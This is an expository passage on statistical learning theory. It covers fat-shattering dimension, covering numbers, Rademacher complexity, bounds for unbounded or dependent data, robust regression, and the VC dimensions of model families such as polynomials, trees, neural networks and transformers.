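Suppose we place heights t₁, …, tₘ at inputs x₁ < … < xₘ. To shatter these points, the functions must produce every pattern of "above" and "below", passing each height by at least γ/2. One such pattern is "above" at xᵢ and "below" at xᵢ₊₁. Since a function cannot fall between the two inputs, neighbouring heights must be at least γ apart. The lowest height must also be at least γ/2 and the highest at most 1 − γ/2, so there is room for at most 1/γ points. The heights γ/2, 3γ/2, 5γ/2 and so on achieve this maximum. The functions can therefore shatter 10 points when γ = 0.1 and 1,000 when γ = 0.001.

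The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the largest number of inputs that a class can shatter with a gap of γ. This means that each input has a fixed height tᵢ and, for every way of marking the inputs "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least tᵢ + γ/2 at the inputs marked "above" and at most tᵢ − γ/2 at those marked "below". fat(γ) cannot exceed the pseudo-dimension, and it never rises as γ grows.

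Papers differ by a factor of two in how they define γ. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the total gap, as above. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023) and *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) require a margin of γ on each side of the height, which makes the total gap 2γ. For non-decreasing functions and γ = 0.1, the dimension is 10 by the first convention and 5 by the second. Below, γ means the total gap.

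Some classes do not get simpler at coarser scales. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives the example of linear functions of p inputs with unbounded weights. Their fat-shattering dimension is p at every scale, because large weights can turn any small gap into a large one.

Smoothness helps when there are few input variables. A function with slope at most L can't change by γ over a distance shorter than γ/L, so on the interval [0, 1] such functions can shatter at most L/γ + 1 points. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) shows that with p input variables, the dimension is of order (L/γ)ᵖ. For L = 1 and γ = 0.1, the dimension is about 10 with one variable and, ignoring constants, 10 billion with ten.

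### Covering numbers

The earlier proof for yes-or-no losses replaced an infinite class with the finite set of label patterns it produces on the sample. Real-valued functions can produce infinitely many lists of values on the same inputs, so the proof for regression groups together functions that nearly agree. A *cover* of radius α is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within α of some function on the list at all n inputs. The *covering number* N is the size of the smallest such list when the n inputs are chosen to make that size as large as possible.

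Rounding every value to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 gives a cover of radius 0.05 for the non-decreasing functions. A rounded function is still non-decreasing, so its values on 1,000 inputs form a sequence of 1,000 levels that never goes down. There are C(1,009, 9) such sequences, or about 3 × 10²¹. The natural logarithm of this number is 49, compared with 693 for the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of "above" and "below".

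The proof then replaces each function with its nearest neighbour in the cover, which changes any average by at most α, and applies Massart's lemma to the N functions on the list. For functions between 0 and 1, the average of the largest gap between expected value and sample mean is at most

2α + √(2·ln N/n).

The α is doubled because the comparison with the ghost sample involves two sets of n examples. As long as ln N grows more slowly than n, the second term approaches zero as the sample grows, leaving an error of 2α.

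A cover of the predictors also gives a cover of their losses. If labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, predictions within α of each other have squared losses within 2α. This removes the need to calculate the dimension of the loss class separately, which was the awkward step for linear regression.

The fat-shattering dimension limits the covering number N, just as the VC dimension limits the growth function. For bounded functions with fat(γ) = d, Aiyer and colleagues show that ln N at radius γ/2 + ε is at most of order d·ln(1/ε)·(ln n)².

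The construction narrows the possible values of each function in steps. Suppose the functions lie between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.2. The construction labels an input "high" where the function is at least 0.1, "low" where it is at most −0.1, and leaves it unlabelled otherwise. Any set of inputs on which these partial labels take every combination is also shattered at scale γ, so the partial labels have VC dimension at most d. An earlier theorem then gives a list of at most n^(7d·ln n) complete labellings such that every partial labelling agrees with at least one of them. A value that is "high" or unlabelled lies between −0.1 and 1, an interval of half-width 0.55. Repeating the step around the new midpoints shrinks the half-width to 0.325, 0.213 and 0.156, and so on towards γ/2 = 0.1.

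### Which error does a finite dimension guarantee?

A finite dimension at one scale does not guarantee arbitrarily small errors. The class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and 0.2 cannot shatter even one point at scale γ = 0.2. But for any sample drawn from a continuous distribution, some function in the class is almost 0 at every sampled input and almost 0.2 everywhere else. Its sample mean therefore differs from its true mean by almost 0.2, however large the sample.

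Prediction is easier in this example because the constant 0.1 is within 0.1 of every function in the class. Its expected absolute error exceeds that of the best function by at most 0.1. No method can guarantee a smaller excess, because the labels at unseen inputs could be near 0 or near 0.2. The natural limit is therefore γ for uniform convergence and γ/2 for learning.

It took more than thirty years to prove that these limits are attainable for every bounded class. Kearns and Schapire, in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, studied problems such as weather prediction, where the same measurements can precede either rain or sunshine, so the learner must estimate a probability. They introduced the fat-shattering dimension into learning theory, although approximation theory already had a version of it. Høgsgaard and colleagues credit Bartlett, Long and Williamson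 (1994) with showing that a finite dimension characterises learnability when labels are noisy. Alon, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler (1997) extended this to agnostic learning and showed that a bounded class has uniform convergence to any accuracy exactly when its dimension is finite at every positive scale.

The 1997 proof established uniform convergence only to within cγ when fat(γ) is finite, with c at least 10. Bartlett and Long reduced c to anything above 2 in 1998. In 2001 Long reached the optimal scale for learning, γ/2, with a sample size of order d/ε³, where ε is the error allowed on top of γ/2. Colomboni and colleagues obtained a smaller sample size, of order d/ε² with no logarithmic factors, but only at a constant multiple of the optimal scale.

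Aiyer and colleagues closed the remaining gap in the scale. For any bounded class, they proved that three properties are equivalent:

- fat(γ′) is finite for every γ′ above γ;
- sample means converge uniformly to within γ;
- some method achieves an absolute error within γ/2 of the best in the class, whatever the distribution.

The number of examples is of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The previous proofs built covers from packings, which are sets of functions separated from one another by some minimum distance, and this doubles the final error. Constructing the cover directly, as in the halving procedure above, avoids this doubling. The learning method in the third property is improper. It builds a cover on the training inputs together with the new input, then predicts with the cover member that has the lowest error on half of the training data.

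The equivalence also shows that common ways of combining models preserve uniform convergence. If several classes with values between 0 and 1 have it to within γ, so does the class of their averages or medians.

Aiyer and colleagues left open whether the logarithms in the sample size are necessary. Five months later, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) removed them for uniform convergence. An error of γ + ε requires only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, and no bound that uses only d can improve on this in general. The theorem does not cover learning at scale γ/2.

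Alon and colleagues' proof modifies chaining, the method that removed the logarithm for yes-or-no losses. In ordinary chaining, two successive representatives of a function can be as far apart as the sum of their distances from it, which is 0.21 for radii of 0.11 and 0.10. This distance therefore stops shrinking as the radius approaches a positive limit such as γ/2. The new proof shifts each new representative towards the previous one without increasing its radius, which reduces the distance in this example to at most √(0.11² − 0.10²), or about 0.046. Alon and colleagues credit ChatGPT with the geometric lemma that makes this shift possible.

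Two questions about covers remain open. Let γ\* be the scale below which the dimension becomes infinite. Aiyer and colleagues show that ln N grows at most like ln n for radii above 2γ\*, and that for some classes it grows almost like (ln n)² for radii between γ\*/2 and γ\*. The exact growth between γ\* and 2γ\* is unknown. When the distance between functions is their root-mean-square difference over the inputs instead of the maximum, Alon and colleagues bound ln N by a quantity of order d·ln³(1/ε), which does not depend on n. They do not know whether a single factor of ln(1/ε) would be enough.

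For squared loss, a finite dimension also lets an analyst store a fitted model in little space. Zhang and colleagues use on the order of d·ln³(2/α) training examples and extra bits, where d is the dimension at a scale proportional to α, to reconstruct a predictor whose empirical risk is within α of the lowest in the class, however large the original sample was.

### Linear functions with limited weights

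Limiting the weights of a linear function does not affect its pseudo-dimension, but it can greatly reduce its fat-shattering dimension. Let the predictor be w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and every input vector x has length at most R. Suppose the class shatters m inputs at scale γ, and choose a sign σᵢ = +1 or −1 for each. One function in the class is above the heights with positive signs and below the others, and another function does the opposite. Adding up the margins for each function and using the better of the two sums to cancel the heights gives

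B·‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≥ mγ/2,

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. This must hold for every choice of signs. But if fair coins decide the signs, the average squared length of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ is just Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖², because the cross terms average to zero. This is at most mR², so for some choice of signs the length is at most R√m. Therefore BR√m ≥ mγ/2, and

m ≤ (2RB/γ)².

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs p. For RB = 1/2 and γ = 0.1, the class shatters at most 100 points, whether each x has a thousand coordinates or infinitely many. Perpendicular vectors x of length R reach this limit if there are enough coordinates. If there are only ten, the pseudo-dimension gives the smaller limit of 10.

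Using this dimension at a single scale gives a poor bound on the sample size. The bound of Colomboni and colleagues requires order (RB)²·fat(cε)/ε² examples for an error of ε, where c is a constant. Since fat(cε) is of order (RB/ε)², the requirement grows as (RB/ε)⁴, so halving the target error would take 16 times as many examples. For non-decreasing functions, whose dimension is of order 1/ε, the requirement grows as 1/ε³.

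The loss comes from describing the whole class at the finest resolution. Approximating the class to within ε takes many functions, but most of them differ only slightly from their neighbours, and a sample can estimate small differences precisely. Chaining uses this by approximating the class at successively smaller radii. For linear functions, halving the radius roughly doubles the square root of ln N but halves the differences between representatives, so each step contributes about RB/√n, apart from logarithms. The required sample size then falls to order (RB/ε)², again apart from logarithms, which a direct calculation removes.

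### Rademacher complexity

The earlier proof used the Rademacher complexity of the losses as a step on the way to the VC dimension. For many classes F, the analyst can instead calculate the complexity of the predictors directly, without using any dimension:

Rad(F) = E[sup_f (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ·f(xᵢ)],

where the σᵢ are again random signs. A single function has complexity zero, and a class that can produce every list of −1s and 1s has complexity one.

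For linear functions with limited weights, the best w for given signs points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ and has length B. So

Rad(F) = (B/n)·E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (B/n)·√(nR²) = RB/√n.

The inequality uses the same cancellation of cross terms as before and the fact that an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. An error of ε thus requires on the order of (RB/ε)² examples, so halving ε requires four times as many.

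Every non-decreasing function between 0 and 1 is an average of functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a single point, so one of these jump functions reaches the supremum. The complexity is therefore the expected maximum of a random walk of n steps, divided by n, which is about 0.8/√n. With 1,000 examples, twice the complexity is about 0.05. For the same quantity, the cover of radius 0.05 gave 0.1 + √(2 × 49/1,000), or about 0.41.

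The sample size of 1,950 follows from this. As in the earlier bound from the contraction lemma, the average gap under squared loss is at most four times the complexity of the predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is then at most

4·0.8/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

which for δ = 0.05 equals about 4.4/√n.

### Kernel regression

Kernel regression is linear regression on a long, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x). It uses only the inner products of the features, which a *kernel* K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) computes without writing the features out. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), which is 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Functions built from this kernel can fit any labels at any finite set of distinct inputs, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite. But K(x, x) = 1 means every feature vector has length R = 1,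 so if the weight vector has length at most B, the complexity is still at most RB/√n.

From this, Mohri derives a bound for squared loss. If no label exceeds RB in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + (8R²B²/√n)·(1 + ½·√(ln(1/δ)/2)).

If labels lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and RB = 1/2, no error exceeds 1, so M = 1 as in the earlier examples. A margin of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence then requires about 1,040 examples, regardless of the number of features.

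Such short weight vectors often fit the data badly. The analyst can instead allow longer ones and clip the predictions to the range of the labels. Clipping does not increase the complexity, so the margin is 4RB/√n plus the usual confidence term. This requires about 45,000 examples for RB = 5 and about 4 million for RB = 50. In a regression with ten inputs, the norm-based bound requires fewer examples than the 96,100 obtained by counting coefficients only if RB is below about 7.4.

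*Kernel ridge regression* controls the length of w by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The solution is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, K is the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The penalty also limits the length of w before the analyst sees any data. If the labels lie between −1/2 and 1/2, setting w = 0 gives an objective of at most n/4, so the minimiser satisfies ‖w‖² ≤ n/(4λ). With λ = n/100, the length of w is at most 5, and the figure of 45,000 examples applies to a Gaussian kernel. A fixed λ gives a weaker guarantee, because the limit on ‖w‖ then grows as √n and cancels the improvement from a larger sample.

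### A class that fails at every useful scale

The functions sin(ωx) from the first section also have infinite pseudo-dimension, but a margin does not help them. The original recipe for ω made some of the sines clear zero only narrowly. A small change makes all of them clear it by almost 1. Place the points at xⱼ = 100⁻ʲ and set

ω = π·Σᵢ cᵢ·100ⁱ,

with cᵢ = 1/2 for each point that should be "above" and cᵢ = 3/2 for each that should be "below". For "above" at the first point and "below" at the second, ω = 15,050π. The sine at x₁ = 0.01 is sin(150.5π) = 1, and at x₂ = 0.0001 it is sin(1.505π), or about −0.9999. As in the original recipe, the terms for other points barely matter: apart from whole turns, they shift the angle at xⱼ by less than 0.016π. Every sine is therefore above 0.998 or below −0.998, as required.

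The fat-shattering dimension is thus infinite even at γ = 1.99, although the functions range only from −1 to 1. The Rademacher complexity on these points is at least 0.998 for every n, since every list of random signs is matched by some frequency. By the equivalence that Aiyer and colleagues proved, no method can guarantee an absolute error within 0.99 of the best sine's, whatever the sample size. Predicting zero for every input already guarantees an error of at most 1 when the labels lie between −1 and 1.

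## What changes when errors are unbounded or examples are dependent?

The VC bounds given so far assume that the loss never exceeds a known limit M and that the examples are independent. Regression problems often break both assumptions. Gaussian noise has no largest value, an unrestricted linear model can be wrong by any amount, and successive measurements in a time series tend to be correlated.

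### A rare error that the sample misses

Suppose y is 0 except in one case in 100,000, when it is 1,000, and the model class contains only the constant 0. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of the exceptions. The empirical risk is then 0, while the true risk is 1,000²/100,000 = 10. If the rare value is a million instead, the same sample has a true risk of 10 million behind it, so no margin calculated from n, d and δ alone can cover every such case.

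The class here has only one member, so its richness plays no part. Vapnik (1999) remarks in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that such examples are easy to construct, so any bound for unbounded losses needs extra information about the functions or the distribution.

Adding a fixed margin to the empirical risk would fail even for Gaussian errors, because recording y in units ten times smaller multiplies the gap between risk and empirical risk by 100. In the earlier bounds, the margin depended on M, which changes with the units. Vapnik's bound for unbounded losses instead multiplies the empirical risk by a factor that works in any units.

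### Vapnik's moment condition

The extra information is a limit on how unevenly the loss is spread. For some order q > 2 and some number τ, every predictor in the class must satisfy

(E[ℓ_f^q])^(1/q) ≤ τ·R(f),

where ℓ_f is the loss of f on a random example. The left-hand side gives large losses more weight than the ordinary mean does. τ is therefore at least 1, and it is large if a few cases account for most of the risk.

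The derivation begins like that of the relative bound, whose capacity term E shrinks roughly like d/n. Applying the bound for yes-or-no losses at each threshold t and integrating gives

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √E · ∫₀^∞ √P(ℓ_f > t) dt.

For unbounded losses, this integral can be infinite even when the risk is finite. If P(ℓ_f > t) is 1/t² for t above 1, for example, the risk is 2, but the square root is 1/t, whose integral diverges. Cortes and colleagues show that a finite moment of order q > 2 prevents this. They split the integral at a threshold, use the fact that the square root is at most 1 below it, and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality above it. With the best threshold, the integral is at most a·(E[ℓ_f^q])^(1/q), where

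a = (1/2)^(2/q) · (q/(q − 2))^((q − 1)/q).

The constant a is about 1.31 for q = 3 and 1.19 for q = 4, and it goes to infinity as q falls to 2. Under the moment condition, the gap is therefore at most a·τ·√E·R(f). Solving for R(f) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f)/(1 − a·τ·√E).

If the denominator is zero or negative, the bound guarantees nothing. Here d is Vapnik's own dimension, as in the relative bound. Vapnik published the result first, but Cortes and colleagues write that the proofs in both of his books seem incorrect, and they give new ones. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) improves on their version by using covering numbers.

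### How τ raises the smallest useful sample

If the inputs and the noise are both Gaussian, the error of every linear predictor is Gaussian too. The third moment of a squared standard Gaussian variable is 15, so τ = 15^(1/3), or about 2.47, applies to every predictor in the class. The table shows the largest multiple of the training error that the risk can reach, for d = 10, δ = 0.05 and q = 3. The last column is for twice this τ.

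| Examples n | τ = 2.47 | τ = 4.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 2.59 | no guarantee |
| 20,630 | 1.80 | 9.03 |
| 100,000 | 1.28 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

The guarantee requires about 3,315 examples when τ = 2.47 and about 15,880 when τ is doubled. E must be below 1/(aτ)², so the required n grows as τ², up to a logarithmic factor. For the earlier linear regression on ten inputs, with d = 102, the guarantee requires about 31,900 examples even with Gaussian errors.

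By the formula, zero training error guarantees zero risk if the denominator is positive. This is possible because the moment condition excludes predictors that err, but only rarely. A predictor with positive risk must err on at least a fraction τ^(−q/(q − 1)) of cases, which is 26 per cent for τ = 2.47 and q = 3.

The constant 0 in the opening example is wrong in only one case in 100,000, so its τ is about 2,150. With d = 1, the guarantee then begins at about 850 million examples, although a sample of 300,000 would include at least one exception with 95 per cent probability. A sample without exceptions gives no sign that τ is large, so the data cannot confirm a value of τ and the analyst has to know it from another source.

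### Light and heavy tails

Vapnik calls the tails of the loss light if the moment condition holds for some order of at least 2, and heavy if it holds only for orders below 2. Under squared loss, an order of 2 corresponds to the fourth moment of the prediction error, so "light" includes distributions that many statisticians would call heavy-tailed, such as Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom. For errors with that distribution, the best q is about 2.2, which makes aτ about 8.0. With d = 10, the guarantee then begins at about 25,700 examples.

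For heavy-tailed losses, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound whose margin falls like n^(−(q − 1)/q), ignoring logarithmic factors. The rate is slower because a single observation can noticeably shift the average. If the loss has moments only up to about order q, the largest of n losses is typically of order n^(1/q), so it alone adds about n^(1/q)/n = n^(−(q − 1)/q) to the average.

| Distribution of the errors | Finite moments of the squared loss | Margin falls like | Increase in n that halves it |
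|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | all orders | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | below 2.5 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | below 1.5 | about n^(−1/3) | about 8 times |
| Student's t, 2.2 degrees of freedom | below 1.1 | about n^(−1/11) | about 2,000 times |

All four distributions have finite variance, so the risk is finite in every row, but in the last row the training error is almost useless as an estimate of the risk.

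### Least squares without a bound on the loss

Weaker assumptions are enough when an analyst only needs a small excess risk. *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (Balázs, Szepesvári and György, 2016) extends the chaining method to unbounded noise and unbounded predictions when the noise's tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. *Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) allows much heavier tails when the function class is convex and the loss is squared.

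Mendelson splits the excess loss of a predictor f into two terms:

(f(x) − y)² − (f_F(x) − y)² = (f(x) − f_F(x))² + 2·(f(x) − f_F(x))·(f_F(x) − y).

The average of this quantity over the training set is zero or negative for the predictor that ERM chooses, so ERM cannot choose f if the first term outweighs the second on the sample. The first term is a square, so unusually large values only help to rule f out. The proof needs a lower bound on the first term's average but not an upper bound, and heavy tails mainly make upper bounds hard to obtain.

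The lower limit comes from a *small-ball condition*, which requires two positive numbers u and Q such that any two members of the class differ by at least u times their root-mean-square difference with probability at least Q. If the differences are Gaussian and u = 1/2, then Q is 0.617. Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−nQ²/2), every f far enough from f_F differs from it by at least u/2 times their root-mean-square difference on at least Qn/4 of the n examples. In the Gaussian case, they differ by at least a quarter of the root-mean-square difference on at least 15 per cent of the examples. The required distance from f_F depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class near f_F.

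The labels enter only through the second term, and they need only a finite second moment. The resulting bound also improves as the noise shrinks, unlike the usual bound for bounded losses. Mendelson compares the two for linear predictors whose absolute weights sum to at most B, with independent bounded inputs of variance 1. If there are more inputs than examples, the usual theorem limits the squared distance from the best predictor to order B²/√n, where n is the number of examples. The small-ball method gives the larger of B²/n and Bσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For B = 10, σ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the usual bound is 1 and the small-ball bound is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

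With heavy-tailed noise, the method's guarantee is weaker at high confidence levels, because a few extreme labels can distort the least-squares fit. Mendelson's *Learning without concentration for general loss functions* shows that ERM with a loss fitted to the noise level can restore confidence similar to that for Gaussian noise.

The small-ball condition can fail badly for ordinary models. For example, a histogram regression with 100 equally likely bins predicts one constant in each bin. Two of these functions that differ in a single bin agree in 99 per cent of cases, so Q is at most 0.01. The failure probability 2·exp(−nQ²/2) then stays above 0.05 until n reaches about 73,800. Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-free robust linear regression*, cite this weakness, which also affects wavelets, as a reason to look for guarantees that assume nothing about the inputs.

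### Linear regression with arbitrary inputs

The goal is to predict almost as well as the best linear function, assuming only that E[y² | x], the average squared label at a given input, never exceeds some constant m². The labels can be heavy-tailed, and even their moments just above the second can be infinite.

No proper method can guarantee this, and a model with one coefficient, f(x) = wx, is enough to show why. Suppose all 1,000 examples in a sample have x = 1 and y = 1. Two distributions could easily have produced them:

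- x and y are always 1, so w = 1 has zero risk.
- In one case in 100,000, x is 10,000 and y is 0. In all other cases x and y are 1. The rare input makes any sizeable coefficient costly, so the best w is close to 0 and has a risk of about 1.

Under the first distribution, a method that returns a w below 1/2 has an excess risk above 1/4. Under the second, a method that returns 1/2 or more predicts at least 5,000 for the rare input, which adds at least 5,000²/100,000 = 250 to the risk. Making the rare input larger can raise this amount without limit, and making it rarer extends the argument to any sample size. Mourtada and colleagues derive the general result from a theorem of Shamir. The result holds even when the labels are bounded.

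An improper method can avoid the dilemma by clipping its predictions. With w = 1 and predictions limited to the range from −1 to 1, the error at the rare input is at most 1 and barely affects the risk. *Truncated least squares* fits the coefficients by least squares, then clips every prediction to the range from −m to m. Mourtada and colleagues prove that its expected excess risk is at most 8m²k/n for a model with k coefficients. With k = 10 and m = 1, 800 examples are therefore enough for an expected excess risk of at most 0.1, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

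The guarantee holds only on average. For some distributions with bounded labels, truncated least squares has an excess risk of order m² with a fixed positive probability, however large the sample. The average guarantee still holds because a clipped predictor is not linear and can beat the best linear one, so negative excess risk on some samples offsets the large excess risk on others. The Forster-Warmuth estimator, another improper method with a similar average guarantee, fails in the same way.

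Mourtada and colleagues therefore construct a third improper method. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is at most a constant times

m²·(k·ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ))/n.

The method combines truncated linear functions with *median-of-means* comparisons, which split the data into blocks, average within each block and take the median of the averages. One extreme label can therefore distort only one block's average. The analyst must supply m and δ in advance. The assumption about the labels is necessary because no method can give a useful guarantee if E[y² | x] has no upper limit. The factor m² can't be replaced by the noise variance, even when there is no noise.

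### Huber regression

A more common remedy for heavy-tailed labels is to change the loss. The *Huber loss* of an error e is e² when |e| is at most a cut-off s, and 2s|e| − s² beyond it. With s = 1, an error of 10 has a Huber loss of 19, compared with a squared loss of 100, so extreme labels have less influence on the fit.

Reducing the influence of large errors also introduces a bias. Suppose y is 100 in 1 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. Let s be the error size above which the Huber loss grows linearly. The constant prediction with the lowest expected Huber loss is about 0.01 for s = 1 and 0.51 for s = 50, and it equals the mean only when s is at least 99. More data do not remove this bias if s stays fixed.

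Feng and Wu (2025), in *Understanding Robust Machine Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, analyse the trade-off for kernel regression with a penalty on the weights. They assume that f\*, the function giving the average label at each input, is bounded, and that the labels have a conditional moment of order 1 + c for some c > 0, so the variance may be infinite. Under these assumptions, a small excess Huber risk implies a small squared distance from f\*, up to a remainder of order s^(−2c). Doubling s divides the remainder by 4 if c = 1, but only by 2 if c = 1/2. A larger s also lets extreme labels affect the fit more, so Feng and Wu increase s with the sample size. They recommend judging a robust method by its distance from f\*, because the Huber risk changes with s.

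### Dependent examples

Dependence between examples reduces the information in a sample. In the extreme case, a data set made of one draw copied 1,000 times contains no more information than a single example. A yes-or-no rule that is wrong half the time then has zero training error with probability one half, however many copies there are.

This example contradicts a theorem in Lauer's 2023 paper that the standard VC bounds hold unchanged for dependent data. In the proof, a separate coin toss determines whether each training example is swapped with its ghost example. These swaps leave the joint distribution unchanged if the training examples are independent, but not necessarily if they are dependent.

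In a time series, the correlation usually fades with distance. If losses j steps apart have correlation ρʲ, the average of n losses in a long series varies about as much as the average of

n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. For 1,000 examples, it is about 333 when ρ = 0.5 and 53 when ρ = 0.9.

The formula applies to a single predictor chosen in advance. A bound for a whole class needs a stronger measure of dependence, such as the *mixing coefficient* β(*a*). This coefficient is the most that any probability could change if everything *a* or more steps ahead were independent of the past. Lauer traces the technical arguments behind most such bounds to a 1994 paper by Yu.

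A simple version deals the series into a interleaved subsamples, each containing every a-th example. Each subsample has μ = n/a members. Treating them as independent changes any probability by at most (μ − 1)·β(a), so the first VC bound applies to each subsample at that cost. The gap for the full sample is at most the average of the largest gaps in the subsamples. If every example has the same distribution and the loss is at most M, then with probability at least 1 − δ − n·β(a), every predictor satisfies

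R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + M·√(2d·ln(eμ/d)/μ) + M·√(ln(a/δ)/(2μ)).

This bound is the earlier one with μ in place of n and a slightly larger confidence term. Suppose each example summarises seven consecutive days of independent daily measurements, and a new example starts every day. Examples seven days apart share no data, so β(7) = 0. For d = 10, M = 1 and a margin of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the bound requires about 152,300 examples, compared with 20,630 if the examples were independent.

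Dependence that never quite disappears requires more examples. If β(a) is 0.9ᵃ, and the 5 per cent failure probability is divided equally between δ and n·β(a), the spacing a must be about 180 and the requirement rises to 4.24 million examples. Using the effective sample size for ρ = 0.9 gives only about 392,000. Much of the difference arises because the bound requires the subsamples to be almost exactly independent. Lauer also points out that mixing coefficients are hard to determine in practice, so an analyst can rarely calculate the bound from the data.

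For least squares, later work adapts Mendelson's methods to dependent data without using mixing coefficients. Lauer cites two 2018 examples, by Simchowitz and colleagues and by Faradonbeh and colleagues, and notes that this approach covers only the predictor that ERM chooses.

A change in a series' distribution over time is a separate problem, because even an accurate estimate of the average risk over the observed period may be of little use for predicting the risk in the next one. Some bounds for such series, including one by Kuznetsov and Mohri (2015), instead concern the expected loss at each step given everything observed before it.

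## How do model families compare in the data they need?

The number of examples a VC bound requires is almost proportional to the dimension of the model class, so dividing one family's dimension by another's gives roughly the ratio of their data needs. This ratio does not show which family will predict better, because that also depends on how well each can fit the target.

Some of the families are neural networks, which pass their inputs through successive layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a fixed *activation function*. A ReLU unit turns a sum z into max(0, z), a sigmoid unit turns it into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1. A transformer is a network for sequences, in which *attention* steps let each position use information from other positions. Below, W is the number of weights, including the constants,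 L is the number of layers, U is the number of units and T is the length of the input sequence.

The results for ReLU and threshold networks come from Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. The transformer results come from two sources. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study classification in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025) study regression in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* and quote a theorem that also covers sigmoid networks. Mpoudeu (2017) proves the count for linear regression in *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*.

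| Family | Dimension | Source | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, p inputs and an intercept | p + 1 | Mpoudeu | exact |
| Polynomials of degree r in p inputs | C(p + r, r) | Dudley's theorem | exact |
| Cubic splines in one input, J fixed knots | J + 4 | Dudley's theorem | exact |
| Regression trees, ℓ leaves, one input | 2ℓ − 1 | argument below | exact |
| Regression trees, ℓ leaves, p inputs | ℓ·log(pℓ) | argument below | upper bound on the order |
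| Threshold networks | W·log W | Bartlett and colleagues | order of magnitude |
| ReLU networks | WL·log(W/L) to WL·log W | Bartlett and colleagues | order of magnitude |
| Sigmoid networks | W²U² | Jiao and colleagues | upper bound on the order |
| Transformer classifiers, hard attention | LW·log(TW/L) to LW·log(TW) | Yang and colleagues | order of magnitude |
| Transformers, softmax attention, H heads, fixed T | W²H²L² | Jiao and colleagues | upper bound on the order |

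For networks, the lower figures describe the architecture with the largest dimension at a given size, so a particular network can have a smaller dimension. The table leaves out nearest-neighbour methods and kernel models with limited weights because the number of coefficients does not determine their complexity.

### Polynomials, splines and trees

A polynomial of degree r in p inputs is a weighted sum of products such as x₁²x₃, in which the exponents add up to at most r. Each product corresponds to exactly one arrangement of r stars and p bars in a row. The number of stars before the first bar is the exponent of x₁, the number between the first and second bars is the exponent of x₂, and so on. Any stars after the last bar are unused. There are therefore C(p + r, r) products, one for each way to choose which of the p + r places hold stars.

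The products are linearly independent, so by Dudley's theorem from the first section, the pseudo-dimension equals the number of products. With ten inputs, a linear model has dimension 11, a quadratic 66 and a cubic 286. The cubic has 1 constant, 10 linear terms, 55 terms of degree two and 220 of degree three. With 100 inputs, a cubic has 176,851 coefficients. If the inputs take only the values 0 and 1, x² equals x, so a cubic in ten inputs has only 176 distinct terms.

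A cubic spline consists of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. If the analyst fixes the knots in advance, the spline is a linear model with the terms 1, x, x² and x³ and one more for each knot. An additive model that sums one such spline for each of ten inputs, with five knots each, has dimension 81. A model that instead uses every product of one term from each input has dimension 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

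A regression tree repeatedly splits the data by comparing one input with a cut-off, and it predicts a constant in each final group, or *leaf*. With a single input, a tree with ℓ leaves is a step function with at most ℓ − 1 jumps. Such trees cannot shatter 2ℓ points, which we can show by grouping the points into ℓ pairs of neighbours. One constant cannot produce all four combinations of "above" and "below" at two points, so each pair has a combination that requires a jump between its members. A pattern that uses such a combination in every pair requires ℓ jumps, but the tree has at most ℓ − 1.

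The tree can shatter 2ℓ − 1 points if their heights increase from left to right. A constant between two of the heights is above the earlier points and below the later ones. The function needs a jump only where it must be below one point and above the next, which happens at most ℓ − 1 times. The dimension is therefore exactly 2ℓ − 1, or 15 for eight leaves. If the cut-offs were fixed in advance, it would be 8.

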